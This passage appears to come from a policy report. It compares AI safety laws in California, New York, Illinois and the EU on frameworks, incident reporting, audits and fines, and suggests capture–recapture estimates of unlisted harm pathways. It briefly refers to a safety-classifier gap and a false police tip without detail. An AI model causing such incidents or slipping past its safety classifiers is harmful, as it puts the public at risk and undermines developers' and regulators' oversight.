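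### What the law requires

Four laws now make parts of this voluntary system mandatory. The details below on New York and on California's incident reports come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on Illinois audits from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Must publish or submit | Must report incidents | Outside audit | Dates |
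|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework | Within 15 days | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public safety framework | Within 72 hours, for critical safety incidents | Not required | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar to California | Broadly similar to California | Every year, by an independent auditor | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
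| EU AI Act | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, under the Code of Practice | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate models itself | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

California's law also protects whistleblowers and covers models that a company uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August.

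These duties would have caught few of the gaps described here. California's law was already in force during the last months of Anthropic's classifier gap, but a published framework can't reveal a fault that its writers don't know about. The false police tip caused no serious harm, so the American laws probably didn't require a report. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, a former US government AI official now at the oversight group Transluce, called Anthropic's disclosure of the October cases voluntary and said it underscored the need for independent verification.

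Incident reporting is weak in most other places too. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses are especially useful for finding unlisted harms because they show how a harm can happen before anyone has suffered much from it.

None of the four laws requires anyone to test whether a developer's list of harms is complete. The EU comes closest, since companies that sign the Code must look for systemic risks beyond the four the Code names, and the Commission could ask how they searched. In Illinois, an auditor will probably compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework, so the auditor would have nothing to check for a harm the framework omits. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks could encourage them to promise less.

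Regulators could at least estimate how much a list leaves out. Suppose a developer and an outside team each write a list of harm pathways without seeing the other's. The developer lists 12, the outsiders list 10, and six appear on both. The outsiders found half of the developer's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all the pathways there are. If so, the total is about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

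The two lists together contain 16 different pathways, so we can estimate that both teams missed about four. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that the two teams search independently, but safety researchers tend to read the same papers and worry about the same things. Their lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, and both teams would have missed more than four pathways.
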